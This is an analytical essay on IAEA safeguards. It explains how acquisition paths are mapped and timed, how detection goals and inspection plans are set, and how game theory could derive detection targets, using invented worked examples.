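Software can list every path in a graph, but it cannot find a process that nobody included. If the analyst in the simplified example forgot that the state could build a secret reactor, the map would lose only one of its eight links but three of its six paths, and the remaining list would still look orderly.

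A gap that affects every country is most likely to be in the physical model, because all the groups draw on it. Parts of it are old, and technology has changed since they were written. Reed and Feldman find that it concentrates on plants operating at industrial scale and covers research, construction and closed plants less fully. But a state building a secret plant will spend years on research and construction before anything operates, and the plant may be small.

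They suggest dividing each process into phases before, during and after operation. The strength of an indicator could then vary by phase. For instance, a filament-winding machine can make centrifuge components but isn't used in a working enrichment plant, so it would be stronger evidence of preparations for enrichment than of enrichment itself. Different experts could also revise different phases, since a researcher who developed a process and an operator who runs it know different things about it.

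Other gaps arise when the group does not know about a laboratory in the country or underestimates what its staff can do. Listing paths one at a time can also hide combinations. The IAEA defines a path as a single sequence that yields a whole significant quantity, but a state might get half that amount by one route and half by another.

Outside researchers can do little to check the maps, because the State-level approaches that use them are internal IAEA documents. Realistic accounting data are also scarce. Mummah therefore created fictional countries and simulated their fuel cycles so that researchers could test new methods without confidential information.

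### Software for drawing the maps

In *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (2014), Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues reported on IAEA staff's use of the agency's internal guide to the analysis, including the difficulties they had. The paper also included suggestions for clearer assessment forms and a proposal for software.

Los Alamos National Laboratory developed a prototype of such software, the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool. *Capabilities of the Acquisition Path Analysis Tool (APAT)* (Miller, Schaffer and colleagues, 2018) describes how the program draws the fuel cycle as a directed graph based on the physical model. Users attach the information that the evaluation group has gathered, and the program helps them evaluate and prioritise the plausible paths and plan verification. Analysts can keep the evidence for each step with the step itself, which should make it easier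 for colleagues to see why the step was included and to question it.

The IAEA now has its own software for path analysis. By the end of June 2025 it had applied the revised procedure to 45 states, all with an additional protocol and a broader conclusion, and it reports that the results are consistent and reproducible. This improves on maps that varied with the group that drew them. But reproducibility is weak evidence that a map is complete, because groups using the same software and physical model will all miss any process the model leaves out. Experts still have to decide which processes go into the model and what a country could build.

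## Estimating how long each path would take

Once the State evaluation group has mapped a country's acquisition paths, it estimates how long the country would need to complete each one. The IAEA wants to detect a weapons effort while other governments still have a chance to stop it. Inspectors will visit many times before a country completes a four-year path, but it may complete a six-month path between two annual inspections.

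The model text for comprehensive agreements supports giving priority to the shorter paths. It provides for the IAEA to concentrate on the stages of the fuel cycle that involve material from which weapons "could readily be made", and to keep its verification of other material to a minimum. The IAEA's 2025 report cites this provision to explain why shorter paths, and paths with more sensitive material, get more frequent and intensive verification. The agency sorts paths into three classes by length:

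- near term, two years or less;
- medium term, between two and five years;
- long term, five years or more.

A mistake in timing can therefore change what inspectors do.

### How the IAEA times a step

Diversion is usually the easiest step to time. The IAEA already knows where the declared material is and in what form, and Renda and colleagues point out that almost any state with nuclear technology can move it.

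Estimating the time for an undeclared facility is much harder, because the facility may not exist. For this estimate, the group uses the model undeclared facility, which has a standard time for processing one significant quantity, and the list of what a state would need to build and run such a plant.

For misuse of a declared facility, the IAEA bases its estimate on the facility's technical features. For a reactor, one obvious feature is its power. As a rule of thumb, a reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes about one gram of plutonium a day per megawatt of heat. A 40-megawatt reactor running constantly would need about 200 days to make 8 kilograms, or one significant quantity. A 4-megawatt reactor would need about five and a half years, so irradiation alone would put the path in the long-term class.

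Much of the evidence about a country's industry comes from trade. In *Analyzing Information On Nuclear-Related Trade, Industrial Capabilities And Technical Assistance*, Ardhammar, Ayache and colleagues (2021) describe how IAEA staff combine trade data, information on local industry and records of foreign technical assistance with the state's own declarations. They write that the result directly affects the assessed length of a path, and therefore the type, intensity and frequency of safeguards.

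Analysts also have to decide what counts as a capability. The IAEA has been assessing countries' industries since the early 2000s, partly to estimate how long a state would need to build a secret plant. *Assessing States' Industrial Capabilities in Support of Safeguards State Evaluation* (2021) argues that the definitions of "industrial" and "capability" determine which activities analysts include, and that different questions call for narrower or broader definitions. Under a narrow definition, a country whose factories make precision car parts but have never made a centrifuge has no centrifuge industry. A broader definition would count those factories as a head start of perhaps several years.

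### An illustrative path

Suppose a state could divert spent fuel and reprocess it in a hidden plant. The numbers here are invented. Diversion takes 1 month, building the plant 18, processing the fuel 3 and converting the plutonium to metal 1. If the state takes the steps in that order, the path lasts

1 + 18 + 3 + 1 = 23 months

and falls in the near-term class. But a government that wanted to avoid detection would build the plant first. The whole path would still take 23 months, but only 1 + 3 + 1 = 5 months would pass between the start of the diversion and usable metal. Until then, inspectors who checked the spent fuel would find all of it in place.

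If building the plant takes 30 months, the path lasts 35 months and moves to the medium-term class.

| Time to build the plant | Order of steps | Whole path | From start of diversion to metal | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | Diversion first | 23 months | 23 months | Near term |
| 18 months | Plant first | 23 months | 5 months | Near term |
| 30 months | Diversion first | 35 months | 35 months | Medium term |
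| 30 months | Plant first | 35 months | 5 months | Medium term |

The IAEA has an extra year to find the building site in the slower state. But once the plant is ready, inspectors have the same five months in both states to notice missing fuel. The length of a path is therefore a reasonable guide to how urgently the IAEA should look for a hidden plant, but a poor guide to how often it should count the spent fuel.

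The old timeliness goals avoided this problem by assuming the hidden plants already existed. A path length that includes construction time is less pessimistic, but its reliability depends on the IAEA's confidence that the state has not already built the plant. So far the agency has applied its revised procedure only to states with a broader conclusion, where that confidence is highest. It is now adapting the procedure for other states with comprehensive agreements.

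The construction estimate matters most in this example because construction accounts for 18 of the 23 months. If it took just two months longer than the group thought, the path would last 25 months and no longer be in the near-term class. Conversion could take twice as long as the group thought and the path would still be in that class, at 24 months.

### The Joint Research Centre's critique

Kim, Renda and Cojazzi (2016), of the Joint Research Centre, reviewed historical evidence and the methods that specialists had proposed for path analysis. They concluded that estimates of completion time can be very uncertain and open to bias, which could make safeguards less effective and less efficient. Inspectors might neglect a path that is shorter than estimated, or spend effort on one that is longer.

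In a 2014 paper on open sources, Renda and colleagues call timing the most analytically challenging part of path analysis. An analyst has to compare how difficult a step is with how capable the state is, and both are hard to judge from outside. They compare this to watching a professional ballerina, who makes something very difficult look easy.

Their theoretical argument comes from production economics, which distinguishes fixed factors of production from variable ones. A factory owner who wants more output this week has to use the existing machines, but over several years can buy more, hire more people or build a second factory. Diversion resembles the short-term case because the material and buildings already exist. Misuse lies in between, since the state can modify a facility only within the limits of its design. With an undeclared plant, almost everything is variable, including how much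 the government spends and how much equipment it buys abroad. In the invented example, the 18 months of construction are the largest and least certain part of the estimate.

The wartime plutonium project at Hanford, in the United States, shows how much a state can shorten a schedule. According to the history that Renda and colleagues cite, it would have taken nearly two decades in peacetime. The builders finished in less than half that time by working faster and carrying out steps in parallel, even though much of the physics and engineering was new. A state today could start with published knowledge that the Manhattan Project had to discover.

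Programmes can also take longer than the engineering requires. Renda and colleagues quote Sweeney and colleagues' *Quantifying Nuclear Weapons Latency* (2009), which found that engineering-management methods tend to give the wrong date for known weapons programmes. Motives and institutional obstacles often mattered more than the efficient use of resources. Renda and colleagues also cite Blue Streak, a British ballistic missile of the 1950s, to show that even an advanced state can struggle to master a new technology.

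This is a problem for the IAEA, which deliberately leaves intentions out of path analysis. Construction time depends partly on how badly the government wants the plant, so the agency still has to assume some level of effort. If it always assumed a wartime effort, it would be less likely to miss a fast programme, but many more paths would count as near term and the classes would be less useful for setting priorities. If it assumed normal industrial construction, it would underestimate how quickly the governments it most needs to catch could build a plant.

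### What past estimates suggest

Intelligence agencies have been making similar estimates since the 1940s. As the Second World War was ending, US agencies thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in 1953, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*. Leslie Groves, who directed the Manhattan Project, predicted that it would take 20 years, and President Truman thought the Soviet Union would never succeed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. All three predictions were too late, so averaging them would not have helped.

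*Misunderestimation* (2006), a study of US failures to predict nuclear weapons programmes, finds that the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others. Because the errors went both ways, they are hard to correct by adding or subtracting a fixed number of years.

Some evidence also suggests that the record is better than its famous failures imply. An analysis published by Good Authority, a political science website, counts British and US estimates of the spread of nuclear weapons technology as correct well over 90 per cent of the time, but continental European agencies were wrong in half of theirs. These figures do not measure how many years the wrong estimates missed by, which matters for path analysis. The same article argues that analysts can estimate a country's ability to build a weapon from its technologies and materials alone, while even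 its leaders may not know how fast they want to build one.

None of this tests the IAEA's estimates directly. The intelligence agencies were predicting finished weapons, and often a government's decisions as well, whereas the IAEA estimates how long a state would need to obtain the metal if it tried. The IAEA's task is narrower and probably easier, but its analysts still have to estimate how long it would take to build a plant they have never seen.

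### The proposed changes

If estimates of path length depend on the analyst, two similar countries could get different inspections for no good reason. Renda, Kim and Cojazzi (2015) raise this concern about fairness and argue that the estimates may be less objective than their supporters had suggested. They propose several changes to the procedure. The IAEA later revised it, addressing some of these proposals better than others.

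| Proposed change | The IAEA's revised procedure |
|---|---|
| Put the test of technical plausibility on a sounder basis | Adds a class for paths of five years or more, so five years need no longer be a cut-off |
| Assess the intrinsic difficulty of a step formally | Uses a model facility with standard processing times and a list of what a state would need |
| Assess the uncertainty in the information collected | Sorts paths into broad classes; the IAEA's 2025 report mentions no error ranges |
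| Give guidance on omitted characteristics of a state that may affect the time | Covers industry, equipment, knowledge and technology; the report does not mention organisation or urgency |

The model facility is a good answer to the second proposal, because every group now starts from the same plant.

The broad classes only partly account for uncertainty. If the group estimates a path at three and a half years and is wrong by a year in either direction, the path stays in the medium-term class. But a path estimated at 25 months is so close to the boundary that even a small error could put it in the wrong class. Renda and colleagues consider an error of five years possible, which is longer than the entire range of the medium-term class.

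Giving each path a probability of belonging to each class would show the uncertainty. In the invented example, suppose the group thinks there is a 30 per cent chance construction takes 12 months, a 40 per cent chance it takes 18 and a 30 per cent chance it takes 30. The path then has a 70 per cent chance of being near term and a 30 per cent chance of being medium term. A planner could treat it differently from a path that is almost certainly near term, though the group would still need a basis for the percentages.

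### Algorithms and human judgement

Some researchers want to replace more of the judgement with calculation. In *State Level Concept*, Koneva and Sednev (2017) propose a mathematical method for quantifying a state's nuclear fuel cycle, which they say gives an objective and impartial assessment of the state's potential. Such a method would at least produce the same result regardless of who used it.

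Cooley and Moran, in *Assessment and Use of State-Specific Factors in the Implementation of Safeguards*, are more doubtful. They concluded that the general characteristics of a state that the IAEA considers, including its technical capabilities, "cannot be meaningfully quantified", though they think performance indicators are possible for some of the elements. Stomps (2025), in *Evaluating Nuclear Fuel Cycles with Incomplete Knowledge*, faces a similar problem because the feasibility of a path depends on subjective characteristics, such as operational capability, that can change over time. Stomps responds with a Bayesian method, which starts from stated probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives.

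Kim and colleagues call replacing human judgement with algorithms contentious and say that it needs an evidence-based assessment. That seems right, because an algorithm that turns "moderate engineering skill" into a 3 out of 5 still depends on the person who chose the 3. With an algorithm, however, a colleague can see the 3 and dispute it. The method is also repeatable, but that does not show that it predicts construction times better than an experienced analyst.

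The IAEA uses software to standardize the analysis but leaves the assessment of the country to people. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software leads each evaluation group through the analysis, applies the agency's goals for covering paths, and gives the minimum frequency and intensity of the safeguards measures needed. If the group gets a path length wrong, the error will carry through to the inspections.

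### When every estimate is wrong in the same direction

Standard times make the estimates more consistent, but an error in a standard affects every estimate that uses it. Suppose ten countries could each complete a certain path in 23 months. If ten groups estimated the time independently, some would probably say 20 months and others 27, and the IAEA would put some of the countries in the wrong class. Colleagues who compared the results might notice the disagreement and ask about it. If all ten groups used a standard that gave 27 months, the IAEA would wrongly put every country in the medium-term class, and there would be no disagreement to prompt questions.

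The experts who helped the IAEA define the model facility came from a fairly wide range of countries, including Brazil, Russia and the United States, though most were European. This reduces the risk that the standard reflects one country's habits, but it does less to counter assumptions that nuclear engineers everywhere may share, such as those formed by building licensed plants to modern safety rules. A state in a hurry might instead accept a crude plant that exposed its workers to radiation and broke down after a few months.

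A shared standard is easier to correct than ten separate opinions, provided the IAEA has something to check it against. Renda and colleagues cite a 2005 catalogue, from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, of how long states took to develop fuel-cycle technologies. Such histories are useful, but they record the pace that governments chose and could afford. A standard based on the average would overestimate the time needed by a government determined to go faster.

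The estimates also go out of date as countries train engineers and import machinery. The revised procedure therefore requires the IAEA to reassess at set intervals each state's ability to develop enrichment, reactors and reprocessing. If a country shortened a path from three years to one between reassessments, the IAEA would plan its inspections around the wrong class until the next reassessment.

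## Setting detection goals and choosing inspections

By this stage the State evaluation group has listed acquisition paths for its country and estimated the length of each. It now has to decide how likely the IAEA should be to detect each path, and which inspections and other work would achieve that.

Under the method the IAEA described in 2014, planners would rank the technical objectives and give those with high priority more frequent and intensive work. An objective's priority would depend on the state's technical capabilities, how close the step it covered came to weapons-usable material, how well the agency could detect that step, and how many paths included it. The ranking would show planners which objectives came first, but not how much work was enough.

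In 2019 the agency began a project to make its planning more consistent between countries. It completed the project in 2023 and finalised the internal procedure in 2024, for states with an additional protocol and a broader conclusion. According to the IAEA's 2025 report, planning now goes like this:

1. The group analyses the paths and determines a path coverage goal for each, which is the level of detection the IAEA wants for the path as a whole.
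2. Each technical objective gets a performance target, the level of detection for that one step. Together, the targets have to meet the goals for all the paths.
3. The group chooses measures that will meet the targets, and decides how often and how intensively to use them.
4. It records these choices in the State-level safeguards approach.

### Goals for paths and targets for steps

The path coverage goal depends on the length of the path and the kind of steps in it. A short path gets a high goal if it starts with diverting separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, or if it involves misusing an enrichment or reprocessing plant. A path that takes many years and starts with natural uranium gets a lower goal. The standards apply across the Department of Safeguards, so two groups that find the same path in similar countries should set the same goal.

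Setting the performance targets involves more choice, because a path can meet its goal through strong detection at one step or moderate detection at several. Under the agency's internal instructions, planners consider whether an effective measure exists for a step and how efficiently inspectors can use it. They can therefore set a modest target for a step that is hard to detect and compensate with a higher one for a step that is easy to check. They also have to consider all the paths together, since a target high enough for one path may be too low for another that shares the step.

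### A worked example

The 2025 report gives no numerical goals and no formula for combining the targets on a path. Listner and colleagues use a simple one in their research proposal, which is separate from the IAEA's procedure. A path goes unnoticed only if every step on it goes unnoticed. If β is the chance of missing a step, and the IAEA detects each step independently of the others, then

chance of detecting the path = 1 − (β₁ × β₂ × … × βₙ)

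Suppose a country has two paths. All the numbers here are invented. On path A, the state diverts spent fuel, which inspectors would detect with a probability of 70 per cent, and reprocesses it in a hidden plant, which the agency would detect with a probability of 40 per cent. The chance of detecting path A is

1 − (0.3 × 0.6) = 82 per cent

Path B is the four-step route through the conversion plant and the research reactor. The chance of detection is 20 per cent for diverting the uranium, 10 per cent for making it into targets, 30 per cent for irradiating the targets and the same 40 per cent for hidden reprocessing. The chance of detecting path B is

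1 − (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6) = about 70 per cent

Three of the four steps on path B are each much more likely to go undetected than to be detected, but the state has to avoid detection at all four.

Now suppose the agency moves some of its analysts to other work, and the chance of detecting hidden reprocessing falls to 10 per cent.

| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Path coverage goal | 80% | 50% |
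| Detection when reprocessing is at 40% | 82% | about 70% |
| Detection when reprocessing is at 10% | 73% | about 55% |
| Goal still met? | No | Yes |

Path B loses more detection probability than path A, but it started with a larger margin above its goal. The group could restore detection on path A either by raising the detection of hidden reprocessing back to about 33 per cent, or by leaving that at 10 per cent and raising the detection of spent-fuel diversion from 70 to 78 per cent. Spent-fuel checks may well be cheaper, because inspectors know where the fuel is and can count it.

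But better spent-fuel checks would not improve detection on path B. If the goal for path B were 60 per cent, both paths would fall short of their goals after the cut, and restoring the search for hidden reprocessing plants would help with both. A step that several paths share therefore deserves extra effort, especially when inspectors have little chance of detecting the other steps on those paths.

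Strong checks at declared facilities also cannot make up for weak detection on a path that avoids those facilities. If a third path had three steps, all in places the IAEA does not know about, and the agency had a 10 per cent chance of detecting each step, it would detect the path only 27 per cent of the time. To reach 50 per cent, it would have to roughly double its chance of detection at every step.

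### When one failure hides several steps

The formula assumes that missing one step doesn't make the agency more likely to miss the next. This assumption is often doubtful. An evaluation group that believes a state is incapable of reprocessing may attribute a discrepancy in the spent-fuel records to a clerical error, and then see nothing odd in an order for hot-cell equipment. A state that has learned the inspectors' schedule can plan several steps around it.

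Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that some failure of this kind hides both steps of path A. The agency still detects the diversion 70 per cent of the time and the reprocessing 40 per cent of the time overall. For those averages to hold, it must detect them 87.5 and 50 per cent of the time when the common failure is absent. The chance of detecting the path is then

0.8 × [1 − (0.125 × 0.5)] = 75 per cent

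Path A now misses its goal of 80 per cent, although the figures for the separate steps are the same as before.

In the worst case, the agency detects the weaker steps only when it also detects the strongest one, so its chance of detecting the path is no better than its chance of detecting the strongest step. Path A would fall from 82 to 70 per cent, and path B from about 70 to 40 per cent, which is below its goal. Path B falls further because its high total came from combining several weak chances. A planner should therefore be more suspicious of a long path with many weak checks than of a short path with one strong check, even if the formula gives them the same total.

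The formula also leaves out timing and counts the detection of any step as success. Other governments may have a year or more to respond if inspectors find a reprocessing plant when it is half-built, but only a few weeks if they find it after the state has separated the plutonium. The first clue may also be ambiguous. An undeclared workshop that handles uranium is a reason to ask questions, and the agency could spend a long time on them while the state continues along the path.

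### Choosing measures and visits

Once the group has set its targets, it looks for ways to meet them. The 2014 document gives an example in which a state diverts spent fuel, reprocesses it in the hot cell of a research reactor and converts the plutonium to metal. The agency uses inspections and accounting records to detect the diversion. For the hot cell, inspectors also carry out design information verification, which means checking that the facility is built and equipped as the state has declared. For the conversion, which could happen anywhere, the agency can use open-source analysis and, if the state has an additional protocol, complementary access.

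Where possible, the approach should include more than one measure for each objective, so that planners can compare their costs and switch if one becomes impractical.

The group then decides how many inspections a facility will have each year (the frequency) and how much the inspectors will do during each one (the intensity). It tries to keep the frequency low by combining tasks. For example, inspectors who visit a research reactor to count the fuel can also look for signs of undeclared irradiation, and might check a nearby laboratory on the same trip.

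Random timing can also make a given number of visits more effective. Take a state that needs five months to turn diverted spent fuel into metal. If inspectors come every six months on a known date, the state can remove the fuel the day after they leave and finish before they return. Suppose instead that each month there is a one-in-six chance of a visit. Inspectors still come twice a year on average, but the chance that at least one visit falls within the five months is

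1 − (5/6)⁵ = about 60 per cent

The state can no longer be sure of avoiding inspectors, although they would still have to notice that fuel was missing. By the end of 2013, the IAEA was using random or other short-notice inspections at 46 facilities and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50. It also had 278 surveillance and radiation systems sending data to headquarters from 123 facilities. The 2025 report calls improved randomisation and advanced technology key to effective and efficient safeguards, while the department has to keep within its existing resources.

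### Pathfinder

The IAEA developed its planning software, Pathfinder, as part of the project to improve State-level approaches, according to Vincze and colleagues. The software guides the path analysis and lets an evaluation group assign a performance target to each technical objective. It then converts the targets into minimum inspection frequencies and intensities.

This last step was a known weakness. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2022) listed 15 top-priority capabilities for which the agency wanted outside support. One was the ability to derive the intensity and frequency of verification from performance targets and to determine detection probabilities, and another was the ability to evaluate effectiveness for a state as a whole. Three years into the project, the agency was therefore still looking for help in working out which inspections would meet a given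 target. By the middle of 2024, according to that year's IAEA report, it had extended its planning software to more types of facility and material.

The software's values are minimums, so a group can plan more work. But when money is short, a manager will probably want a good reason to exceed them, so how the agency chose the values matters a lot. An error in them would affect every country, as would an error in the standard processing times.

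### Review and the annual plan

Several levels of senior management and a departmental committee review the finished approach, and the head of the Department of Safeguards approves it. The agency also consults the national or regional authority responsible for safeguards, mainly about practical arrangements for fieldwork. Each year the group writes an implementation plan, with a schedule of the activities it has selected.

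After the work is done, the agency checks whether the planned activities were capable of meeting the technical objectives, whether inspectors and analysts carried out all of them, and whether they did so well enough to reach the planned level. If the work falls short of an objective, the agency may plan additional activities. The first check is the important addition to the old scoring under the Safeguards Criteria, because inspectors could complete every planned activity and still miss the objectives if the plan was badly chosen.

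For states without a broader conclusion, the 2014 document kept activities based on the Criteria as the main way to meet objectives at declared facilities, with some flexibility.

### Targets for undeclared steps

At declared facilities, the IAEA can plan inspections around the probability of detecting a diversion within a certain time. For example, an inspector who samples cans in a plutonium store knows how many cans there should be. But nobody can list all the buildings in a country that might contain a small reprocessing plant, or say what share of them the agency has checked.

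Under the 2014 document, the agency would therefore specify its work on undeclared activities in more general terms and leave the details to the annual plan. Under the revised procedure, the agency addresses these steps with visits, particularly complementary access, and with work at headquarters and regional offices. Analysts routinely evaluate information and, if necessary, run searches aimed at a sensitive technology, such as enrichment. The performance targets also set how often the agency reassesses the country's technical capabilities.

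*Performance Targets for IAEA Detection of Undeclared Nuclear Activities*, by Arno (2022) of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describes what such a target would look like. IAEA presentations suggested that the agency would define the targets by how often it would carry out particular analyses at headquarters and, where possible, field activities such as complementary access. For instance, a made-up target for hidden reprocessing might be two reviews of satellite images and one complementary access visit a year, instead of the 40 per cent chance of detection in the worked example. Arno uses fictional states with different capabilities to show how planners could choose the frequency, depth and focus of this work.

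A target of this kind is easy to plan and to check, but it cannot go into the formula for path A. The formula needs a probability to multiply by the 30 per cent chance of missing the diversion, and the target gives only a number of activities, two image reviews and a visit. To judge whether the path meets its goal, the agency has to assume, explicitly or not, how much those activities add to detection.

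### Effort or effectiveness

Goodman, Adams and Lockwood (2019), in *Performance Targets for Safeguards Effectiveness at the State Level*, argue that targets need "genuine metrics of safeguards effectiveness". The three US State and Energy Department officials want the IAEA to use the targets to define its effectiveness goals, work out how much inspection it needs, judge afterwards whether it has succeeded, and account for its work to member states. A count of analyses is of some use for the last purpose but little for the others, because the agency can carry out every analysis on schedule and still have almost no chance of finding a hidden plant.

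There is also a political reason to measure effectiveness. *The Use of Performance Metrics for the Assessment of Safeguards Effectiveness* (2016) points out that safeguards principles such as efficiency, non-discrimination and concentration on sensitive material sometimes conflict. If the agency inspects one country less than another, a common measure of effectiveness would let it show that it met the same standard in both.

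Listner and colleagues describe estimating detection probabilities for undeclared steps as an unsolved task, and they consider four ways to do it.

| Method | Where the probability comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Assume the 90 per cent detection achievable at declared facilities when the agency uses all its measures, and 45 per cent when it uses half of them | Almost impossible to validate |
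| Bayesian | Start with a probability that the state is running the hidden activity, update it using the indicators in the physical model, and simulate how often analysts would miss the activity | No good basis for the starting probability |
| Historical frequency | Divide the number of undetected cases by the number of all cases of non-compliance | Very few cases |
| Process | Estimate the chance of an error at each stage of the analysts' work and combine them | Someone still has to estimate the error at each stage |

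Another problem with the historical method is that nobody can count the cases that are still undetected. The Bayesian method conflicts with the IAEA's rule against judging intentions. Listner and colleagues say the method would have to give every state the same starting probability to avoid discrimination, though they admit that this hardly reflects reality.

The process method seems the most useful of the four, because it helps managers find the weak point. It divides the work into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and reporting, and assumes that errors at these stages are independent. An error at any one stage is enough for the agency to miss the activity. For example, an analyst who is very good at reading satellite images can still miss a plant if nobody ordered an image of the right valley. If each of the five stages has a 10 per cent chance of failure, the agency misses the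 activity 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent, of the time.

Two of the officials who argued for genuine metrics had already accepted that these have limits. In *The Role of Performance Targets in Safeguards*, Lockwood, Gazze and Goodman want targets for diversion and misuse to state a probability of timely detection. They say the agency cannot quantify detection of undeclared activities in the same way, and suggest it measure "due diligence" instead, meaning how well it finds and follows up indicators of hidden work, and whether its picture of the state's capabilities is up to date.

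This narrows the disagreement considerably. Counting analyses is a reasonable way to plan work and check that staff have done it, and it is more honest than putting a made-up 40 per cent into a formula. But it becomes a problem if the IAEA treats a full count as evidence that it would have detected a violation. The IAEA made that mistake in its old scoring of the Safeguards Criteria, and it would be worse here because inspectors using the Criteria at least had a list of items to count.

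More effort also brings diminishing returns. *How Much is Enough*, a Joint Research Centre paper, describes the balance of effort between diversion, misuse and undeclared activities as unresolved, and applies search theory, the mathematics of looking for hidden objects. In the simplest model, a random search, each equal block of effort has the same chance of finding an object that earlier blocks missed. If the first block has a 40 per cent chance of finding a hidden plant, two blocks have a 64 per cent chance and three have 78 per cent. The third block adds only 14 points, and the agency might gain as much with less effort at another step. If the plant is inside an existing building and emits nothing that satellites or samples can detect, more of the same searching will not improve the chance of finding it.

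The agency can at least measure how well its staff do particular tasks. Moran and Creasy (2019), in *Monitoring of Performance to Improve Effectiveness of IAEA Safeguards*, discuss performance targets like those some member states had asked for, and tests of whether staff have carried out activities effectively. The IAEA already has quality checks on laboratory measurements, metal seals and reviews of camera footage. It could also test the search for hidden plants by adding invented clues to the material analysts review and recording how many they notice. This would give a measured detection rate for one part of the work, but only for the kinds of clue the testers had thought to invent.

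## Calculating an inspection plan with graphs and game theory

If the IAEA knew its chance of detecting each step, it could calculate which inspections to pay for. Clemens Listner, Morton Canty, Irmgard Niemeyer, Arnold Rezniczek and Gotthard Stein have developed a method for doing this. Their work was centred on Forschungszentrum Jülich, a German research institute, and the German government sponsored it as part of its support for IAEA safeguards. The fullest account appeared in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management* in 2015.

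The method is a research proposal. Vincze and colleagues describe the IAEA's Pathfinder software as applying coverage goals that the agency has already set. The Jülich researchers instead try to derive the goals from what a government would gain by cheating and what it would lose if inspectors caught it.

They use game theory because a government, unlike an earthquake or a failing pump, can look for the weakest point in the inspections and aim for it. A memo published by the Stanton Foundation cites a 2010 report by the US National Research Council, which similarly argues that probabilities alone may not capture how a deliberate adversary behaves. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) traces this branch of game theory to arms control problems in the 1960s.

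### From expert grades to the value of a path

The method starts with the map of material forms and processes described earlier. Experts grade each link separately on technical difficulty, time and cost, from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive). The mean of the three grades is the link's weight, and the sum of the weights along a path is the path's length, l. This length is a score, whereas the IAEA measures path length in years.

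Suppose experts give the secret import of highly enriched uranium grades of 3, 2 and 2. The weight is 7/3, or 2.33, and since the path has only one link, this is also its length. A second path, on which the state diverts low-enriched uranium and misuses a declared plant to enrich it further, has a length of 3. The value of a path to the state is

d = l₁ / l

where l₁ is the length of the shortest path. The import path therefore has a value of 1, and the second path a value of 2.33/3, or 0.78.

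This ratio is meaningful only if the grades are proportional to difficulty. A step graded 2 is harder than a step graded 1, but probably not exactly twice as hard. The experts could have expressed the same opinions on a scale from 1 to 4 by raising every grade by one. An eight-link path of length 9 would then have a length of 17, and the shortest path a length of 3.33. The value of the longer path would fall from 0.26 to 0.20, although nothing about the state had changed.

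The value is also relative to the state's own best option. A state with excellent nuclear engineers and a state with hardly any would each have a path with a value of 1. If a state finds a new path that is easier than all its others, the others lose value even though they have not become harder.

Participants in a 2014 workshop raised doubts about the grades themselves. *Systems Approach to Arms Control Verification* (Allen, Dreicer and colleagues, 2015), whose co-authors include three of the method's developers, describes an exercise about an imaginary treaty limiting two nuclear-armed states to 500 deployed warheads each. The participants found the measures broadly suitable, but noted that a state might prefer a long, stealthy build-up to a quick one, and that cost might matter little to a government that already pays for a weapons industry. The first point also applies to a hidden enrichment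 plant. A government in no hurry may choose a slow path because it is easier to hide, but the method treats a slow path as less attractive.

### When cheating stops paying

The next step is to assign payoffs to the state and the IAEA for each outcome.

| | No alarm | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| State complies | State 0, IAEA 0 | State −f, IAEA −e |
| State follows a path of value d | State d, IAEA −c | State −b, IAEA −a |

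For the state, b is the loss from being caught and f is the smaller loss from a false accusation. The IAEA's worst outcome is a violation it misses (c), followed by a violation it detects (a), and then a false alarm (e). Analysts can choose any values for the IAEA that keep this order.

Let D be the chance that the IAEA detects the path, which the researchers get by multiplying the chances of missing each step. A state that follows the path can expect

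d(1 − D) − bD

If there are no false alarms, a state that complies gets 0. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if d(1 − D) is no larger than bD, which means that

D ≥ d / (b + d)

When b = 1, the government would lose as much by getting caught as it would gain by succeeding on the best path. The IAEA then needs a 50 per cent chance of detecting a path with a value of 1, and about 33 per cent for a path with a value of 0.5. If the government cares much less about getting caught and b is only 0.25, these figures rise to 80 per cent and about 67 per cent.

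False alarms make deterrence harder, because a state that may face an accusation anyway has less reason to comply. If α is the chance of a false alarm, a complying state can expect −fα, and the condition becomes

D ≥ (d + fα) / (b + d)

With d = b = 1, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and a false-alarm loss of 0.5 raise the required detection probability from 50 to 51.25 per cent.

The researchers derive their own value for b from the IAEA's old standard of 90 per cent detection at the most sensitive facilities. They assume that 90 per cent is exactly enough to deter a state from its best path, which gives b = 1/9. With this value, a state would gain nine times as much from obtaining the material as it would lose from getting caught. If 90 per cent was more than the IAEA needed for deterrence, b should be larger and all the targets lower.

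They tried this value on an imaginary state with a complex civil fuel cycle. Their software found 2,060 paths, and they calculated targets for 21 of them. The table shows six of these paths, with the detection each would need if b were 1 instead.

| Path | Length | Value d | Target with b = 1/9 | Target with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Import highly enriched uranium | 2.33 | 1.0 | 90% | 50% |
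| Divert low-enriched uranium, misuse a declared enrichment plant | 3.0 | 0.78 | 88% | 44% |
| Divert spent fuel, misuse a declared reprocessing plant | 3.67 | 0.64 | 85% | 39% |
| Divert uranium ready for enrichment, enrich it in a hidden plant | 4.33 | 0.54 | 83% | 35% |
| Divert uranium at the mining stage, then misuse declared facilities for seven steps | 9.0 | 0.26 | 70% | 21% |
| Divert uranium at the mining stage, then use hidden and declared facilities for seven steps | 12.0 | 0.19 | 64% | 16% |

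With b = 1/9, the grades have little effect on the targets. The last path is five times as long as the first, but its target is only 26 points lower. Changing b to 1 lowers that same target by 48 points, so an evaluation group's choice of b could influence the inspections more than its grades do.

### Why an unpredictable plan can do more

The IAEA usually can't afford to cover every path at once. Suppose a state has two paths, with values of 1 and 0.5, and b = 1. The IAEA can pay for only one check, which has a 90 per cent chance of detecting the path it covers and no chance of detecting the other. If the IAEA always checks the same path, the state takes the other one.

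Now suppose the IAEA chooses at random, checking the first path 60 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent. The chance of detection is

- 0.6 × 90 = 54 per cent on the first path, which needs 50 per cent;
- 0.4 × 90 = 36 per cent on the second path, which needs about 33 per cent.

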